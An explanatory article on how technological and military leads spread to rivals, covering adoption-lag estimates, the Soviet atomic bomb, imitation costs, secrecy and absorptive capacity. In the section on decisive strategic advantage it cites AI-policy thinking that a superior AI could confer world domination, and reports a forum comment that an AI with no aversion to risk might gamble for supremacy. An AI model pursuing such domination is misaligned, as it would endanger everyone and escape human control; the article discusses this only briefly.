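# How quickly technological and military leads diffuse to rivals

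## What is a technological lead, and how is it measured?

A technological lead is the advantage a country, company or laboratory has when its version of a technology is better than its rivals'. Such leads tend to erode, because rivals copy the leader's products, steal its designs, hire its people, buy its machines or work out the same thing themselves. Economists use the term "diffusion" for the spread of a technology from its inventors to other users. Leads have lasted anywhere from months to decades.

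The time a technology takes to reach other countries varies widely. According to Republic World's *Soviet Union successfully tested its first atomic bomb*, the United States exploded the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and the Soviet Union followed on 29 August 1949, a little over four years later. Electricity spread far more slowly, though nobody kept it secret. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 World Intellectual Property Organization working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, estimates the delay for 73 countries, counting from 1882, when the first commercial power station opened in New York. The median delay was 54 years, and the slowest tenth of countries waited at least 71 years, until 1953 or later. Electricity was not unusual, since Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, put the average delay for 15 technologies at 45 years.

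The atomic bomb spread faster than electricity partly because of the effort countries put into building it. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, the Soviet leadership put all work on uranium energy under a special committee led by Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. Few countries pursued electricity with that urgency, and electricity also needed power stations, wires and customers with electrical appliances.

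The two figures also measure different things. The four-year figure is how long one unusually determined follower took to set off a single bomb. The 54-year figure is the median delay across 73 countries before real use of electricity began, though the fastest tenth took 19 years or less. The bomb has no median delay, because most countries have never built one.

### Time and level

The *frontier* is the best version of a technology that exists anywhere at a given time. A follower's distance from it can be measured in years or in performance. A *lead in time* is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level, while a *backward-looking lag* is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. The *gap in level* is how much better the leader's technology is today, as a ratio or a difference.

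Personal computers illustrate the difference between the two counts of years. Vietnam in 1994 had as many of them per person as the United States had in 1980, according to Fink and colleagues. Vietnam's backward-looking lag in 1994 was therefore 14 years. The American lead over Vietnam in 1980 was also 14 years, though nobody could have known it then. The size of the American lead in 1994 depends on how fast Vietnam went on to add computers. Estimating a current lead in time therefore requires a forecast, while a backward-looking lag can be calculated from good records.

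A follower's backward-looking lag equals the time it needs to reach the leader's present level only if it repeats the leader's past pace. Suppose the leader has improved by 3% a year and the follower is now where the leader was ten years ago, so its backward-looking lag is ten years. If the follower improves by 6% a year from now on, it will reach the leader's present level in about five years. At 1% a year, it will take about thirty.

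Converting a lead in years into a gap in level requires knowing how fast the frontier improves. *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (Nelson and Phelps, 1966) gives the simplest version of this conversion, in which the technology in use today equals the frontier of *w* years ago. If the frontier improves at a rate *g* each year, the leader's level divided by the follower's is (1 + *g*)^*w*. At 3% a year, a follower ten years behind faces a gap of 34%. At 30% a year, a follower one year behind faces a gap of 30%, and the leader's level is almost 14 times that of a follower ten years behind.

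Nelson and Phelps found a fixed delay unrealistic, and they also offered a model in which the follower closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each year. That share is the *diffusion rate*. In symbols, with *T* for the frontier, *A* for the follower's technology and φ for the diffusion rate:

d*A*/d*t* = φ(*T* − *A*)

As long as the frontier keeps moving, this follower never fully catches up. The gap, as a share of the follower's own level, settles at the frontier's growth rate divided by the diffusion rate. If the diffusion rate is 10% a year and the frontier grows at 3%, the gap settles at 30% and the follower trails by a little under nine years. If the frontier grows at 30% instead, the gap settles at 300%, which makes the leader four times as good, but the follower trails by only about four and a half years. Someone who measured only the lag in years would see it nearly halve and miss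 that the leader's margin had grown tenfold.

The difficulty in measuring a lead by level is choosing the scale. A year means the same thing in every field, but a 30% gap may be in speed, cost or accuracy, and a country can be ahead on one and behind on another. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study of two economies competing in artificial general intelligence (defined there as AI that can fully substitute for human labour), separately measures the quality of the technology, the extent of its deployment and the stock of hardware.

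### How followers catch up

Followers can reach the leader's level in four ways. They can invent the technology independently, using science that is open to both sides. They can imitate a product that they can see, buy or capture; taking a finished example apart to learn how to make it is called *reverse engineering*. They can steal information, such as drawings, formulas or computer code. Finally, they can gain know-how through the movement of people and machines, since an engineer who changes employer takes experience along and a machine tool incorporates some of what its maker knows.

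Borrowing is probably more common than independent invention. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) cites a 1958 suggestion that most innovations result from borrowing, and several later studies that support it. Followers also combine methods. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) describes the Chinese military's strategy as absorptive, with most technical effort going into inventions from elsewhere, which China obtains by reverse engineering, purchase and theft. The Soviet Union also combined methods to build its atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the American programme, leaked detailed information about its plutonium bomb in June 1945, before the first test. Espionage could not supply uranium, though, and the lack of it was the greatest Soviet hurdle, according to EBSCO's *Atomic Explosion in the USSR*. The Soviet Union captured some in Germany, and after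 1945 obtained more from Eastern Europe and eventually from its own territory.

*Tacit knowledge* is know-how that people gain from practice and that documents do not fully convey, like a welder's sense of when a joint is about to fail. War on the Rocks quotes former US defense secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors, who drew the military conclusion that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen."

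Scholars disagree about how far this protects a leader. Many in international relations have assumed an "advantage of backwardness", meaning that latecomers close the gap cheaply because the leader has already paid for the research. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, question that assumption for modern weapons. In their interview with Gady (2019), *Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority*, they argue that complexity has made espionage and reverse engineering less useful than they once were. If that is right, the protection should be weaker for simpler technologies and for any whose essentials fit in a document.

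The follower's own abilities matter as much as the leader's secrets. Cohen and Levinthal coined the term *absorptive capacity* for a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and use it commercially. They argue that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows. In one experiment they cite, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned another language, LISP, much more effectively than students who started from scratch, partly because they already grasped the concepts behind it.

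Firms build this capacity through their own research and through experience in production, so a research department that discovers little may still be useful because it helps the firm understand what others discover. Hiring one well-read expert is seldom enough, because colleagues need the background to follow what the expert reports. Cohen and Levinthal add that a firm that fails to invest in a field early may be shut out of it later.

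Nelson and Phelps had noticed something similar on American farms. Better-educated farmers adopted profitable techniques earlier because they could judge from farm journals which ones were promising. Less educated farmers got less from the journals, so they sensibly waited until a neighbour had succeeded. Education speeds up the follower in both of the Nelson–Phelps models, by shortening the delay in one and raising the diffusion rate in the other. The same stolen drawings may therefore save a well-educated follower years and be nearly useless to a less educated one.

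### First example, production in quantity, effective use

Saying that a rival has a technology can mean that the rival has built a first working example, produced the technology in quantity, or used it effectively, and these events can be years apart.

The device the Soviet Union tested on a tower in August 1949 was a first working example, and the only one it had. Production in quantity came later, and by 1951 the Soviet stockpile held 29 bombs of the same model, according to the encyclopedia article *RDS-1*. To use the 4.7-tonne bomb effectively, the Soviet Union also needed aircraft able to carry it to a distant target past enemy defences, and crews trained for the task. The bomb's designers had started on this problem before the test by dropping the bomb from an aircraft without its plutonium charge to check the mechanisms, as the Presidential Library's *The first Soviet atom bomb was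 tested* recounts.

Civilian technologies can take decades to come into wide use, even in a leading country. Electric motors took nearly two decades after their first demonstration to reach 5% of American manufacturing, and another two decades to reach 50%, according to Synthesis' *Diffusion of New Technologies* (2011). A country that built its first motor ten years late could in principle still have electrified its factories before the United States did. Economists therefore distinguish the *adoption lag*, which is the number of years between a technology's invention and its first real use in a country, from the *intensity of use*, which is how widely people there use it once it has arrived.

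Which event matters most depends on the technology. A single generator in a capital city does very little for a country's income, but the first Soviet nuclear test was enough to change American policy. According to EBSCO's *First Soviet Nuclear Weapon Test*, President Truman announced the explosion on 23 September 1949 and soon approved programmes to expand the stock of nuclear material and develop the hydrogen bomb.

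### Decisive strategic advantage

The most extreme lead is a *decisive strategic advantage*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term in *Superintelligence* (2014) for an advantage, technological or otherwise, large enough to allow its holder complete world domination. Bostrom was writing about AI, and according to Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, much thinking on AI policy now assumes that a sufficiently superior AI would confer such an advantage. How large the advantage must be depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have allowed someone to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

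Bostrom's definition specifies a level of advantage but no length of time. Duration matters because domination takes time to carry out. The leader has to get from a first example of a technology to production in quantity and then to effective use before its rivals can counter it.

The American atomic monopoly is the standard test case, and readers of Bostrom debated it in the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post in an online reading group on his book. JoshuaFox thought the monopoly might have been decisive, since the United States could have attacked Soviet cities with the few bombs it had and built more while the Soviet Union was off balance. Lumifer doubted this, arguing that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its army and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, had good air defences, and would not have been crippled by the loss of a few cities.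 Larks added that a government facing even odds of supremacy and destruction would probably decline the gamble, whereas an AI with no aversion to risk might take it.

Nobody can settle what would have happened, as Lumifer conceded, but the disagreement comes down to how many bombs the United States could have built and delivered in the four years before the Soviet test. The case for a decisive advantage would have been even weaker with a one-year lead and much stronger with a twenty-year lead.

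That reasoning takes the length of the lead as given. A *self-reinforcing lead* helps its holder advance faster, so the gap widens unless copying offsets the effect. In Sytsma's account of how this might work with AI, better systems are deployed more widely, which brings experience and income, and the income pays for more hardware. In Sytsma's simulations, some early leads fade as the technology spreads while others compound into lasting economic dominance, and a follower gets much more for its effort if it acts while the gap is still small.

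## How long do new technologies take to reach other countries?

The 54-year delay for electricity and the 45-year average for 15 technologies both draw on the Cross-country Historical Adoption of Technology (CHAT) dataset. The dataset, which the economists Comin and Hobijn (2009) describe in *The CHAT Dataset*, covers 104 technologies in 161 countries over about two centuries, ending in 2003. They compiled it from historical yearbooks and data from bodies such as the World Bank and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Some series count equipment, such as the tonnage of sailing ships, while others count output, such as tons of steel from a particular kind of furnace, or users, such as households with cable television. Coverage is uneven, with 44 technologies from health care and two from tourism.

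CHAT records yearly amounts for each technology, not the year it arrived, and in many countries these records begin long after the first use. Comin and Hobijn therefore had to infer the arrival date from how the amounts grew.

### Inferring an arrival date from a curve

Their model treats a technology such as the steamship as a stream of improved versions. Bringing each version into a country has a fixed cost, and a supplier pays it once the expected profits are large enough. Soon after the technology arrives, each new version adds a lot to the few already there, so use grows fast. Later versions add proportionally less, and growth settles down to a steady rate. Leaving out the terms that adjust for the size and income of the economy, the curve is:

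ln(use) = *a* + *bt* + *c* ln(*t* − *T*)

Here *t* is the current year and *T* the year of arrival, so the adoption lag is *T* minus the year of invention. The last term adds *c*/(*t* − *T*) to the yearly growth rate, so it contributes five times as much ten years after arrival as it does fifty years after. If two countries are otherwise alike, the one with the steeper curve in 1920 therefore started later. A later start moves the whole curve to the right, while a lower *a* moves it down, so the country uses the technology less intensively however long it has had it.

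Comin and Hobijn estimate the parameters *b* and *c* from American data and assume that they are the same everywhere. In the 2008 draft of their paper, the estimated arrival dates for steam and motor ships are 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. Counting from the first American steamboat patent in 1788, the lags are 25, 80, 113 and 171 years. Each arrival date is the year in which a curve of the assumed shape would have to start, so a steamship may well have docked in Nigeria before 1959. The Japanese date is especially uncertain because the Second World War destroyed most of the country's merchant fleet and the model explains only 14% of the variation in the Japanese series.

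In the draft, the method gave a usable date for only about two-thirds of 1,278 combinations of country and technology. For many of the rest, it dated a technology's arrival more than ten years before its invention, because the records were noisy, started too late or covered a civil war. Comin and Hobijn suspect that leaving out the unusable cases makes poor countries seem to have adopted technologies faster than they did, since those cases include many old technologies that poor countries adopted slowly.

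### Lags for particular technologies

The time varies very widely. In the draft, the average was 47 years, the median 35, and the standard deviation 39. Differences between technologies accounted for 54% of the variance and differences between countries for 18%, so the time depends more on the technology than on the country adopting it.

Later studies give similar averages. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, found an average of 42 years for 25 technologies in 139 countries, and Fink and colleagues found 41 years for 31 technologies. Both used CHAT and much the same model, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears. The table gives some of Fink and colleagues' estimates. A tenth of countries adopted the technology within the time in the "fastest tenth" column, and a tenth took at least the time in the "slowest tenth"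 column.

| Technology | Invention | Average lag (years) | Fastest tenth | Median | Slowest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 | 32 | 146 | 180 |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 | 17 | 77 | 122 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 1 | 54 | 92 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 12 | 34 | 66 |
| Passenger aviation | 1903 | 28 | 6 | 24 | 53 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 39 | 59 | 65 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 11 | 14 | 17 |
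| Wind power | 1978 | 23 | 13 | 25 | 33 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 9 |

Newer technologies have generally reached other countries faster. Comin and Hobijn estimate that a technology invented ten years later reaches the average country 4.3 years faster. The trend was nearly the same before and after 1950, so it began long before the internet or postwar globalisation. The gap between early and late adopters has also narrowed. The median country trailed the fastest tenth by 60 years in rail freight, 22 in cars and three in personal computers. Solar power is an exception, and Fink and colleagues suggest that infrastructure, ease of scaling and government support may explain why renewable energy has spread differently from digital technology.

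The shortest lags may be unreliable. The logarithm in the formula is defined only when *T* is earlier than the first data point, so a country's estimated lag cannot be longer than the time from the invention to its first recorded figure. The median lag and the lag for the slowest tenth of countries are both 69 years for tractors and both 51 years for fertiliser. Counted from each invention, these lags end in 1961, probably because the UN farm statistics begin then. It is unlikely that so many countries adopted both technologies in a single year.

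The same problem affects several technologies that Fink and colleagues added. Their figures for electric cars start in 2010, 37 years after the General Motors prototype that they count as the invention, and the average lag is also 37 years. Their series for second-generation mobile networks starts nine years after the invention, and the average lag is eight years. For third-generation networks the figures are six and seven years, and for fourth-generation networks they are three and two. They report that lags have shrunk about six times as fast for inventions since 1990 as for earlier ones, but these three networks are the only inventions since 1990 in their sample. The decline in lags from railways to cars and aircraft is more trustworthy, because the estimated dates for those technologies are spread over many decades.

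### Arrival and intensity of use

Comin and Mestieri asked why incomes in rich and poor countries had diverged if technologies were reaching poor countries sooner. They compared 17 rich countries, which they call Western although the group includes Japan, with the rest of the world. The figures below come from the trend lines they fitted to all 25 technologies.

| Year of invention | Typical lag, Western countries | Typical lag, other countries | Intensity of use in other countries, relative to Western |
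|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 55% |
| 1900 | 20 years | 34 years | 37% |
| 1980 | 11 years | 14 years | 25% |

The difference in arrival times shrank from 42 years to about three, while the difference in use grew. The trend in use fits the data much less closely than the trend in arrival times, as the date of invention explains only 11% of the variation in how intensively technologies are used outside the West. But it still appeared after several changes to the model, including one that let demand for technology rise faster or slower than income.

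*Technology Diffusion*, a handbook chapter by Comin and Mestieri (2014), cites research on cotton mills around 1910, when spindles and looms had already spread to many countries. Most of the difference in productivity between countries came from how intensively the mills used these machines, which a count of countries with mechanised spinning would not measure.

Average income in the Western countries was 1.9 times that of the rest in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. In Comin and Mestieri's model, the two trends together produce about three-quarters of that increase. The late arrival of new technologies caused much of the widening in the nineteenth century, and low intensity of use caused most of it in the twentieth.

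The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that national power depends more on how widely a technology spreads through a country's economy than on having it first. Comin and Mestieri's results support him to the extent that power depends on income. They don't apply to a weapon such as the atomic bomb, where a single test can matter.

*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) found that countries' use of a typical technology had converged at about 4% a year, a rate at which a gap halves in 17 years. Convergence was three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925. This and the later finding of divergence can both be true, because the later finding compares newer technologies with older ones. Within one technology, the gap narrows because late starters are on the steep part of the adoption curve while early starters have reached the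 flat part. The gap may not close completely, though, and in Comin and Mestieri's estimates the gap that remains in the long run is larger for newer technologies.

Fink and colleagues see signs that this has changed. Developing economies use the average technology at 53% of the intensity of advanced ones, but the figure is 98% for third-generation mobile networks and 135% for fourth-generation ones. These mobile figures measure how many people live within reach of a network, whether or not they own a phone. Personal computers and the internet, which are measured by machines and users, are at about 50% and 44%. Developing economies have probably caught up in coverage but not in use.

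### Usage lags and persistent gaps

Adoption lags don't measure how intensively a country uses a technology, and intensity is hard to compare between technologies as different as tractors and telephones. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito addressed this with the *usage lag*, which is how many years earlier the United States used a technology as intensively as a given country does. In the handbook chapter, Comin and Mestieri give the example of Uruguay, which in 1990 produced as much electricity per person as the United States had in 1949, a usage lag of 41 years. Spain in 2002 had as many personal computers per person as the United States had in 1989, a lag of 13 years.

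Across ten technologies, a country's lag in using a technology was often as long as its lag in income per person. A country far behind in one technology was usually far behind in the others too, which suggests that the obstacles are mostly general rather than specific to each technology. In an earlier study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Comin and Hobijn found that the speed of adoption depended most on a country's education and skills, its type of government, its openness to trade and whether it had adopted the preceding technologies. The last factor helps explain why countries that start behind tend to remain so.

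Some technology gaps are far older than the industrial era. Comin, William Easterly and Erick Gong recorded which technologies people had in the territories of modern countries in 1000 BC, AD 0 and AD 1500. They used 12 technologies for the first two dates and 24 for the third, scored each as present or absent, and averaged the scores for agriculture, industry, transport, communication and warfare. On this scale from 0 to 1, Europe averaged 0.66 in 1000 BC and 0.87 in 1500, while the Americas averaged 0.24 and 0.14. At all three dates, Asia scored higher than Africa, which scored higher than the Americas and Oceania.

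The American scores could fall without people there losing any technologies, because the list for 1500 was longer and more advanced. The scores also don't measure how widely people used each technology. They show that a gap can last 2,500 years, but the Americas had almost no contact with Europe or Asia in that time, so people there had little chance to copy. Modern rivals can buy each other's products and read each other's journals.

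### Lags among the leading economies

The 45-year average across 166 countries is a poor guide to competition between two powerful ones, since most of the 166 were not trying to catch the leader. In Comin and Hobijn's model, the delay is the time until adoption becomes profitable, but a government that feared its neighbour would not wait for that. The average therefore describes ordinary commercial spread, including to countries with little money and few engineers.

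The Western column in the table of trends comes closer to the case of serious rivals. It gives a lag of 37 years for an invention of 1820, 20 years for one of 1900 and 11 years for one of 1980. Fink and colleagues' trend for 17 advanced economies gives 39, 23 and 13 years. These lags can overstate a lead because they start at the invention, and the leading country also needs time to adopt it. Extending Comin and Mestieri's trend back to 1788 gives a typical Western lag of about 47 years for an invention of that date. If the United States took 25 years to adopt the steamship, the typical Western country was roughly 22 years behind it, rather than 47. This estimate is rough because it combines two studies.

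Averages for rich countries still combine those that tried hard to catch up with those that did not. Japan is a better test, because it set out to industrialise after the Meiji restoration of the 1860s brought in a new government. According to Comin and Hobijn, Japan had adopted steamships with about as long a lag as Latin American countries. It adopted later nineteenth-century inventions as quickly as other industrial countries did, and twentieth-century ones about as quickly as the United States. It adopted the blast oxygen furnace, a modern steelmaking process, five years sooner than the average for other members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Incomes caught up more slowly, with Japanese income per person rising from 42% of the OECD average in 1870 to only 56% in 1920.

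Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan later caught up in much the same way. Their adoption lags for inventions from before 1950 were often longer than those of sub-Saharan Africa, but they adopted later inventions about as quickly as the OECD countries did. The change took a few decades, so predictions based on a country's past lags can be badly wrong.

Leading countries sometimes help others catch up. In *Technology Diffusion and Postwar Growth*, Comin and Hobijn (2011) found that the countries that gained most on the United States after the Second World War had also begun adopting new technologies faster, and that this acceleration was associated with American economic aid and technical assistance. They interpret this as evidence that the transfers drove growth in Western Europe and Japan. The correlation alone cannot prove this, since American aid may have gone to countries that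 were about to recover anyway. Either way, the speed at which allies caught up is a poor guide to how quickly an adversary would, because the leader would try to slow the adversary down.

Another weakness of the averages as evidence about rivals is that CHAT mostly measures use. A country that imports all its computers counts as an adopter as much as one that designs and builds them. This hardly matters for consumer technologies, but it matters a great deal for strategic ones because a supplier can stop selling them. A country may learn to make a technology decades after it starts using it, or never, and adoption lags don't measure that delay.

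### The spread of AI use

Generative AI use has spread across borders faster than any technology in the table. According to Fink and colleagues, the United States accounted for more than 70% of worldwide traffic to generative AI services when they launched. Its share fell to about 25% within a month and later settled near 20%. By mid-2023, ChatGPT alone had about 500 million unique users a month, which Fink and colleagues compare to 12.5% of the world's workforce.

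These figures count monthly visitors to a website, so they don't measure adoption lags in the way the earlier estimates do. A person who tried ChatGPT once counts as a user for that month, and the figures don't measure how much work people did with it. They also stop in 2023. ChatGPT could spread quickly because anyone with an internet connection could open it on a device they already owned. OpenAI supplied the computing power from its own data centres, so other countries gained access to the technology without gaining the means to build it.

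## How much cheaper and faster is copying than inventing?

Adoption lags mostly measure how long a technology takes to come into use, so they are a poor guide to how long an inventor stays ahead of other producers. The best evidence on that comes from economists who asked companies how much time and money it takes to copy a competitor's product.

Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner did the first such study in 1981. According to Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, they collected data on 48 new products from major chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the north-eastern United States, choosing both the firms and the products more or less at random. Rivals had already imitated 34 of the products. For the other 14, the innovating firm estimated the cost and time of imitation, and some firms may have overestimated how hard their products were to copy.

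The study defined imitation cost as everything a rival spends to bring its version to market, including applied research, specifications, a prototype or pilot plant, factory equipment, and the start of manufacturing and marketing. If the original had a patent, this also included the cost of "inventing around" the patent (designing a version it does not cover). Imitation time ran from the start of the rival's applied research to the day its version went on sale. The study covered only legal imitation, not theft.

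On average, imitation cost about 65% as much as the original innovation and took about 70% as long. Copying saves so little because research is only part of the expense. *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States* (Mansfield 1988) breaks down what American firms spent on new products introduced in 1985. Applied research and specifications made up 26% of the total, the prototype or pilot plant 17%, and equipment, manufacturing start-up and marketing the remaining 57%. An imitator that skipped the research and specifications, and half of the prototype work, would still spend about 65% of the innovator's total.

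Costs and times varied widely around these averages. For about half of the 48 products, imitation cost either less than 40% or more than 90% of what the innovator spent, and for about half, it took either less than 40% or more than 100% of the innovator's time. Products that were cheap to copy also tended to be quick to copy. In *R&D and Innovation*, Mansfield (1984) attributes much of the variation in cost to the share of the innovator's spending that went into research, whether the product was a drug that needed regulatory approval, and whether it was a new use for a material that another firm had patented.

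For about one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing. In many of these cases, the innovator had superior know-how from long experience with related products and processes. Its patents did not reveal this know-how, and rivals could not easily obtain it. The imitations were not better products, so higher quality does not explain their cost.

### How soon the first copies appear

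These ratios leave out the time before an imitator begins work, so they do not measure the length of a lead. A more direct measure is the time from launch to imitation, which was four years or less for 60% of the successful patented products.

Patents did little to prevent imitation. The firms estimated that a patent typically raised the cost of imitation by 11%, or about 30% for prescription drugs, whose composition a rival could otherwise work out cheaply. They thought patents had delayed the first imitator by less than a few months for about half of the innovations, and by four years or more for about 15%.

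Mansfield also reports that important new techniques in coal mining, steel, railways and brewing generally took more than ten years to reach all the major American firms. A leader may therefore lose its monopoly early, when the first imitator appears, and still be ahead of most competitors for a decade.

More important innovations also take longer to copy. In *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) asked 650 research managers in 130 industries how long a capable firm would need to duplicate a competitor's innovation well enough to have a significant effect on the market. For a typical unpatented product, the median answer was a year or less in 85 of 129 industries. For a major patented product, it was a year or less in only eight industries and one to three years in 64. In the other 57, the median answer was more than three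 years or that timely duplication was impossible.

Costs followed the same pattern. In about half of the industries, the median manager thought a rival could copy a typical unpatented product for 50% or less of the original research and development cost. In a third of the industries, the median manager thought copying a major patented product would cost more than the original research and development, or that nobody could do it in time. Managers usually estimated that only three to five firms could duplicate a major innovation, and six to ten a typical one.

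These are managers' opinions about their industries, whereas Mansfield and his colleagues collected figures on particular products. But the opinions suggest that the 70% average is too low for major innovations, since most of the products in Mansfield's sample were probably not major.

### When rivals learn what the leader is doing

Rivals can learn about a new product before it goes on sale. Mansfield's 1985 study of 100 American firms, *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?*, found that rivals knew of a firm's decision to develop something new within about 12 to 18 months, on average. They generally knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year.

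Firms can learn about a rival's technology through conversations between engineers. According to von Hippel's *The Sources of Innovation* (1988), much of the know-how that engineers need is too specialised for anyone to publish, and the people most likely to have it work for competitors that make similar products. Developing it in-house can be slow and expensive, so engineers have good reason to ask. The managers in Levin and colleagues' survey rated conversations lowest of seven ways to learn about a competitor's technology, so engineers may share useful details this way more often than whole designs.

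Early leaks could shorten a lead considerably. Suppose a firm spends four years developing a product. A rival that starts on launch day and takes 70% as long will finish 2.8 years behind. If the rival instead learns of the project after 15 months, starts at once and again takes 2.8 years, it will finish less than three weeks behind.

That near-tie generously assumes that the rival can copy as quickly as Mansfield's imitators, who could usually buy the finished product, test it, take it apart and see whether customers wanted it. A rival that knows only about the decision can infer that a well-informed competitor considers the product feasible and worth the money, but it still has to find out how to make it. If it needs the full four years, it will finish 15 months behind. Later leaks about the design could shorten that delay, while hesitating over whether to believe the news or pay for a response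 would lengthen it.

The example also assumes that the leader decides to develop the product on the first day. Mansfield's studies measure the innovator's time from the start of applied research, which may come before that decision. If the leader does a year of research first, news of the decision reaches the rival after 27 months, and the rival finishes about a year behind even if it needs only 70% of the leader's time.

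*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, a later study, used citations to trace how ideas spread through the American economy and found longer lags. The most common delay was 3.3 years for science spreading from one firm to another and 4.8 years for technology spreading among the same firms. These results are compatible with Mansfield's figure of about a year, since a firm may know how a product works well before it does anything with that knowledge that would lead to a citation.

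### What firms rely on to protect a lead

Levin and colleagues also asked the managers how well different methods protect the competitive advantage from an innovation, on a scale from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). "Learning by doing" in the table means moving quickly down the learning curve, with costs falling as the firm gains production experience.

| Method | New processes | New products |
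|---|---|---|
| Patents to prevent copying | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Secrecy | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Head start | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Learning by doing | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Sales and service | 4.6 | 5.6 |

A head start and learning by doing scored well above patents for both products and processes. Secrecy scored above patents only for processes, which a firm can hide inside its factory. A product is hard to hide because the firm wants to advertise and sell it. Patents scored best in drugs and other chemicals, probably because it is easy to show that a rival's molecule is identical to a patented one. In most industries, competitors could legally invent around patents.

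The time needed to copy an innovation had almost no correlation with how highly managers rated a head start. A firm can benefit from being first even if copying is quick, because it gains customers and production experience before the copy arrives. It may also have improved the product by then, so that the rival has only matched an older version.

By the 1990s, firms were apparently relying much more on secrecy. *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) reports a 1994 survey of 1,478 American industrial laboratories. Respondents said that secrecy and a head start had each effectively protected just over 50% of their product innovations, and that patents had protected the smallest share of any major method. Secrecy ranked first or second for protecting products in 24 of the 33 industries that could be compared with the earlier survey, up from none in 1983.

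The two surveys used different wording, which could explain some of this change. But firms had also become more worried about how much a patent application reveals, and a 1995 pilot survey by the National Science Foundation likewise found secrecy far more important than patents. Japanese firms that answered the same questions at about the same time, however, rated secrecy the least effective of the major methods.

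In theory, secrecy should matter most for the largest advances. *Little patents and big secrets* (Anton and Yao, 2004) models two competing firms, one of which has found a cheaper way to make something. Disclosing the method shows the rival how strong the innovator is, which leads the rival to produce less, but it also gives the rival something to copy. When legal protection is weak, the innovator patents and fully discloses a small improvement but protects a very large one mainly by secrecy. If real firms behave this way, the finding that rivals copied 60% of patented products within four years leaves out some of the most valuable leads.

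### Why copying requires research

The managers in Levin and colleagues' survey rated a firm's own research as the most effective way to learn about a competitor's technology. For new products it scored 5.0 out of 7, compared with 4.8 for reverse engineering, 4.6 for buying a licence and 4.1 for hiring the competitor's researchers. One manager explained that research into what a competitor had done could also help the firm's other projects.

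Absorptive capacity explains the high rating, since a firm's own research helps it make sense of what leaks out. In *Innovation and Learning*, Cohen and Levinthal (1989) show that leaks within an industry can increase research spending, because they give a firm more to learn from its competitors and it needs research of its own to do so. If a leader's secrets leak, its rivals may therefore spend more on research. Economists traditionally expected leaks to discourage research, since a firm gains less from a discovery that its competitors can use.

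Several kinds of data fit this account. Mansfield found that countries that spend heavily on research in an industry tend to start making new products early, even when another country invented them. In *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, Aghion and Jaravel cite a 2004 study by Griffith and colleagues in which research spending increased both innovation and the transfer of technology from elsewhere. Correlations like Mansfield's may arise partly because countries with many good engineers both do more research and copy faster. Experience can also make a team less receptive. Cohen and Levinthal cite evidence that project groups talk less to outsiders the longer their members have worked together.

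Aghion and Jaravel use a simple equation to separate the two sources of a follower's progress. With *A* for the follower's technology and *T* for the frontier, as in the Nelson–Phelps model, the follower's yearly gain is:

gain = *n*(γ − 1)*A* + *m*(*T* − *A*)

The first term is the follower's own innovation, where *n* is how intensively it innovates and γ is the factor by which each innovation multiplies its productivity. The second term is imitation, where *m* corresponds to the diffusion rate. Both *n* and *m* depend on research effort.

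If *m* is the same for everyone, a country further behind gains more from imitation, an effect known as the "advantage of backwardness". With the frontier at 100 and *m* at 10% a year, a follower at 50 gains 5 points a year by copying and a follower at 25 gains 7.5. But a country that is far behind may lack absorptive capacity, such as the skilled people it needs to understand frontier technology. If that reduces *m* to 5% for the follower at 25, it gains only 3.75 points and may fall further behind.

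Complexity can also make copying expensive. Levin and colleagues found that guided missiles were very expensive to copy even though patents protected them poorly, presumably because they are hard to reverse engineer. The growing complexity of weapons may help explain why some military gaps last.

### American and Japanese firms

If absorptive capacity matters, some followers should be better than others at using outside technology. Mansfield tested this in a 1988 comparison that surveyed 50 Japanese and 75 American firms. Both groups said the Japanese developed and introduced new products and processes faster and more cheaply. The Japanese firms estimated that the Americans took 18% longer and spent 23% more, while the American firms estimated the differences at 6% and 10%.

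Mansfield then compared 30 pairs of firms, each with an American and a Japanese company of similar size in the same industry. He asked separately about products that used the firm's own technology and products that used outside technology. With their own technology, the American and Japanese firms did not differ significantly in time or cost. With outside technology, the Japanese firms took about 25% less time and spent about 50% less than they did with their own, while the American firms saved little time or money.

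American firms saved time and money when developing products from outside technology, but lost those savings in bringing the products to market. Mansfield attributes this partly to American firms' heavy spending on marketing, whereas Japanese firms were more likely to make significant technical changes to a borrowed design and reduce production costs. Japanese firms also devoted about two-thirds of their research and development to better processes and one-third to better products, while American firms did the reverse.

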